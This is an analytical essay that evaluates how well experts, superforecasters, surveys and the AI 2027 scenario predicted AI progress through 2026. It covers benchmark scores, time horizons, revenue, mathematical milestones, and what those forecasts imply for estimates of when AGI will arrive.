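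The programming result is uncertain because it rests on few problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, a score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps on a different set of problems, since the benchmark's questions change. A reader pointed out under the institute's post that the 33% was five problems out of 15. The forecasting question also counts the best score on any set, so a lucky score still counts even if later scores are lower. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of 15 about 16% of the time, and at least one of four such models would do so about half the time.

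Todd writes that AI had reached the three-hour time horizon most people expected by April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the figure as 3 hours 6 minutes, which METR published on 8 May for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast but not the superforecasters' or the experts'. AI has probably passed those since. METR's November figure of 27 hours at 50% success would correspond to about 5 hours at 80% if the ratio between GPT-5's horizons at those two success rates still held, although METR measured it on a newer set of tasks. The superforecasters were slightly closer than the experts on this question, contrary to Todd's overall ranking.

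Todd's October review will contain more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters erred equally often in each direction. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as a score passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. This timing affects the count of misses, but it doesn't explain an error as large as 32% against 94%.

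Revised data can also make a good forecast score badly. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. LEAP's question about work hours gave respondents a baseline of 2% for November 2024, but a later version of the study behind that baseline gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who saw 2% and answered 4% expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, the share grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated its growth even though their forecast of its level was too low.

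### A Millennium Prize problem

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

On 5 September 2026, AI agents settled the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026) reports that OpenAI set groups of agents to work on the remaining Millennium problems, and that a group of roughly ten thousand settled this one about 88 hours later. The agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can develop a point of infinite speed in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to run the whole proof through the proof checker Lean. Computers also checked November's AI-assisted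 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, as VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

If the researchers thought a solution equally likely in every year, their median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. The LEAP panel's median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, and Todd put it at 7%. We can't conclude from one surprise that the panel was badly calibrated. But the most optimistic tenth of the experts had given at least 44.5%, which makes the result more than four times as likely under their forecasts as under the median expert's.

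Murphy and colleagues also collected the forecasters' reasons, some of which can be checked. Many of those with high forecasts relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and would show it within a year or 18 months. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. It was solved about two months later than he predicted, but a different company solved it first. On the other side, a mathematician on the panel thought that the AI of 2025 could not do creative work of this kind, and several others thought it would take entirely new kinds of model.

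Some forecasters gave low probabilities for a different reason. They thought the question could hardly resolve as "yes" by 2027, because the institute can't award the prize until at least two years after a solution is published. If the organisers wait for the award, a forecaster who expected no mathematical progress could still get an excellent score for 2027.

Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened about six years later, and judged the overall forecast "just right".

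### Forecasts that ran too fast

The AI 2025 survey avoids the problem of early scoring, because its organisers chose the questions beforehand and scored them all at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the survey's 421 participants, most of whom had found it through a newsletter or social media. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

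| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

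SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath each have two starting values, which are the scores before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The organisers updated the starting values on the form several weeks after the survey opened, so the median combines forecasts from people who saw different ones.

Some participants reasonably expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to climb quickly to about 90%, where benchmarks tend to saturate. But Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a score of 88% would have required one model to solve more problems than all of them had together.

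Fifteen people on the forecasting platform Metaculus were much too optimistic about FrontierMath. Their median forecast in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with the middle half of their combined distribution between 52% and 78.5%. The result was 40.7%, almost exactly what the AI 2025 participants had predicted for the same date. Taken alone, the Metaculus question would suggest that forecasters overestimate progress in mathematics, whereas Todd's forecast for 2026 would suggest that they underestimate it.

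The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own rating of each of four dangers from its models. OpenAI raised three of them, for which the median forecasts had been 60%, 30% and 65%. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Companies control some of the measures that forecasters try to predict, and OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast can't be scored.

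### How the AI 2027 scenario got its grade

The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. The scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June, but it reached that level around October. The rise took about six months instead of two, which gives a multiplier of roughly a third.

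The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first, so that a group of similar predictions can't dominate, gives 58 to 66%. Averaging the predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice affects the dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. At 84%, it would begin in May 2027.

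Some multipliers depend more on the baseline used than on AI progress. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line the project mistakenly put on its graph. Coding uplift was behind schedule mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

By July 2026 the estimate had risen to about 75%, and the project later gave a range of 70 to 90%. Newer data was one reason for the rise, but the forecasters had also removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by then, and the best real score was 74.5%. Replacing old scores with current ones is reasonable, but removing a prediction already known to have missed also raises the average.

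The forecasters graded themselves, but they published the spreadsheet so that others could repeat the calculation. A grade below 100% is also less of a failure than it sounds because, as Todd notes, the scenario described the outcome its writers considered most likely, and their median forecasts were later.

### Company leaders and disputed verdicts

Todd suggests allowing six to 18 months for anything company leaders expect within six. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) suggests a much worse record. By September 2026 this website had settled 5 of the 11 predictions it follows, and only one had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join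 the workforce in 2025.

The two assessments differ partly because the ledger marks each prediction yes or no at its deadline. If a prediction comes true a year late, the ledger records a miss, while Todd treats it as a modest error. Amodei's claim may be an example, depending on whose code counts. AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but Google DeepMind is one of the companies most likely to use AI for coding.

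The ledger's fourth miss shows how much a verdict can depend on the grading rule. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger grades this forecast by the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice but weaker evidence against his claim about ability, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better. The site uses two AI models to check its verdicts, but this check can confirm that a verdict follows from the rule even if the rule doesn't fit the claim.

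Altman's prediction about agents failed by the ledger's rule, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judge their own description of 2025 agents in *AI 2027* fairly accurate. Both forecasts concerned the same products, but *AI 2027* also predicted that the agents would be unreliable and would struggle to find many users, which made its forecast easier to satisfy.

The ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be ones that sound improbable, so a low success rate among them doesn't show how reliable company leaders are in general. The only success came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is not a company leader. He had bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

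A prediction is much easier to score if it concerns an action that others can observe. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected at least one AI company to claim that it had created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Greg Brockman of OpenAI came close enough to making that claim in September 2026, when he said he thought we were there. Roose's forecast can be scored without deciding whether Brockman was right. The same collection quotes Anthony Aguirre's warning that humanity had a year or two left to decide whether to replace itself with machines, which is harder to score because it is hard to imagine what would prove it wrong.

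People can disagree about whether a forecast came true even when it concerns a numerical benchmark. ForecastBench compares AI systems with people at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human forecasters by 2028. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the organisers announced that AI had probably drawn level, meaning that the scores were statistically indistinguishable. The superforecasters were predicting when AI would beat the human forecasters, not when it would match them, so their date could still be right.

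*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. On some questions the systems receive the current prediction-market price, which is already a good forecast, so a system can score well by copying it. None of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten the price after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, a test that wrongly passes 5% of entrants would pass about 26 by luck.

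One way to avoid a one-sided list is to set an easy and a hard target for each subject in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) did this for five subjects, giving each easy task an 80% chance of success that year and each hard one 20%. If those probabilities are right, about four of the easy tasks and one of the hard ones should succeed, so the results can show that the forecasts were too cautious or too bold. However, the forecaster left much of the scoring to AI models, which might rate AI performance too generously.

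### Extending a line against using judgement

In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, extending the current trend and assuming no change. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that the median was more accurate than extending the trend. The 38 questions covered much more than AI, and many were about things that change slowly or rare events that did not happen, which favors both simple methods.

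The forecasters did worse on the AI questions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and the Olympiad gold medal, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than the world achieved, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

The AI 2025 survey can be compared more directly with fitted curves, because Pimpale and colleagues had fitted them to three of the same benchmarks. Their higher forecasts for January 2026 were 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, while the survey's medians for the end of 2025 were 88% and 62%. The results were 80.9% and 82%. The curves were slightly closer on both, but both methods were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, by similar amounts. On RE-Bench, the survey's forecast of 1.1 was much closer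 to the result of 1.13 than the curve's 0.73. However, 0.73 was the lower of the curve forecasts, for agents with plain tools.

Forecasters often extend a trend, and they disagree mainly about which one to extend. When the LEAP survey on time horizons opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, as METR first estimated, it will reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is the experts' median forecast. If it doubles every 4 months, it will reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. Todd says his worst forecasts came from going halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

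The experts' forecast for an 80% horizon of 8 hours implies slower growth than every measured trend. Their median date was 2030, against 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would have to take almost three years for the horizon to reach 8 hours in the middle of 2030. Individual panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of energy or chips, but their combined forecast will soon prove too late if growth continues at even a third of its past speed.

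A simple projection can depend heavily on the forecaster's choice of starting point, as FrontierMath shows. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so extending the odds of success makes more sense than extending the percentage. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, or odds of 0.69. A forecaster who starts from 24% a year earlier finds 2.2-fold growth in the odds and predicts 60% for the end of 2026. One who starts from 2%, the score just before o3, finds 34-fold growth and predicts 96%. The second forecast was nearly right, but it is easy to pick the better starting point in hindsight.

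Even an aggressive revenue projection would have been too low. Many AI 2025 participants assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling from an updated starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

### From next year's scores to AGI's date

These results are relevant to AGI forecasts because whatever raises benchmark scores may also bring AGI closer. Someone who thought in 2025 that progress was about to stall should have changed their mind by late 2026, and probably moved their AGI date earlier.

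But scored forecasts mostly test how fast AI is improving, and the date of AGI also depends on how far there is to go. If AGI is a distance d away and AI covers p of that distance each year, the wait is d/p years. Suppose a forecaster's central estimate is 10 years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 2 in the pace and a factor of 3 in the distance. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

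√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.30

which is a factor of about 3.7, or a range from 2.7 to 37 years. If scored forecasts then revealed the pace exactly, the range would shrink only to between 3.3 and 30 years. Another year of excellent benchmark forecasts would hardly narrow it further.

In the AI 2025 survey, participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. At the end of the year, Epoch AI found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups' accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer one group's AGI dates over the other's.

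People who expect AGI at very different times may agree about benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland expected it around 2031. Epoch AI describes their disagreement as largely about what benchmark scores mean, so benchmark scores are unlikely to settle it.

The LEAP panellists' long-run forecasts changed little on average after the surprises of 2025. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how much AI will affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. They may have been too slow to learn from their errors, or thought that mathematics and programming scores are weak evidence about the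 economy in 2040. Both surveys came before AI solved a Millennium problem.

Forecasters who predict benchmarks accurately are not reliably accurate on other questions about the same year. The AI 2025 participants were close on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected the public to worry about technology three times as much as it did. Most forecasters, including Todd, rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. A forecast of AGI has to combine predictions about all of these over a much longer period.

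Todd's rule for company leaders has a similar limit. It comes from 18 months of predictions about products and abilities that were already on the way. Those predictions were late by a factor of up to three, which doesn't show how late a prediction will be when a necessary discovery might still be missing. If the rule did apply to AGI, a prediction of three years would mean three to nine.

Checking forecasters' reasons may be more useful than checking their scores. A LEAP panellist who gave a Millennium problem little chance of being solved because they believed language models can't produce deep new ideas can no longer rely on that reason, and should revise any AGI forecast based on it. The proof doesn't affect forecasts based on other reasons, such as the difficulty of building robots. Murphy and colleagues gathered 1.7 million words of forecasters' explanations, so it should be possible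 to see which reasons failed and who still relies on them.
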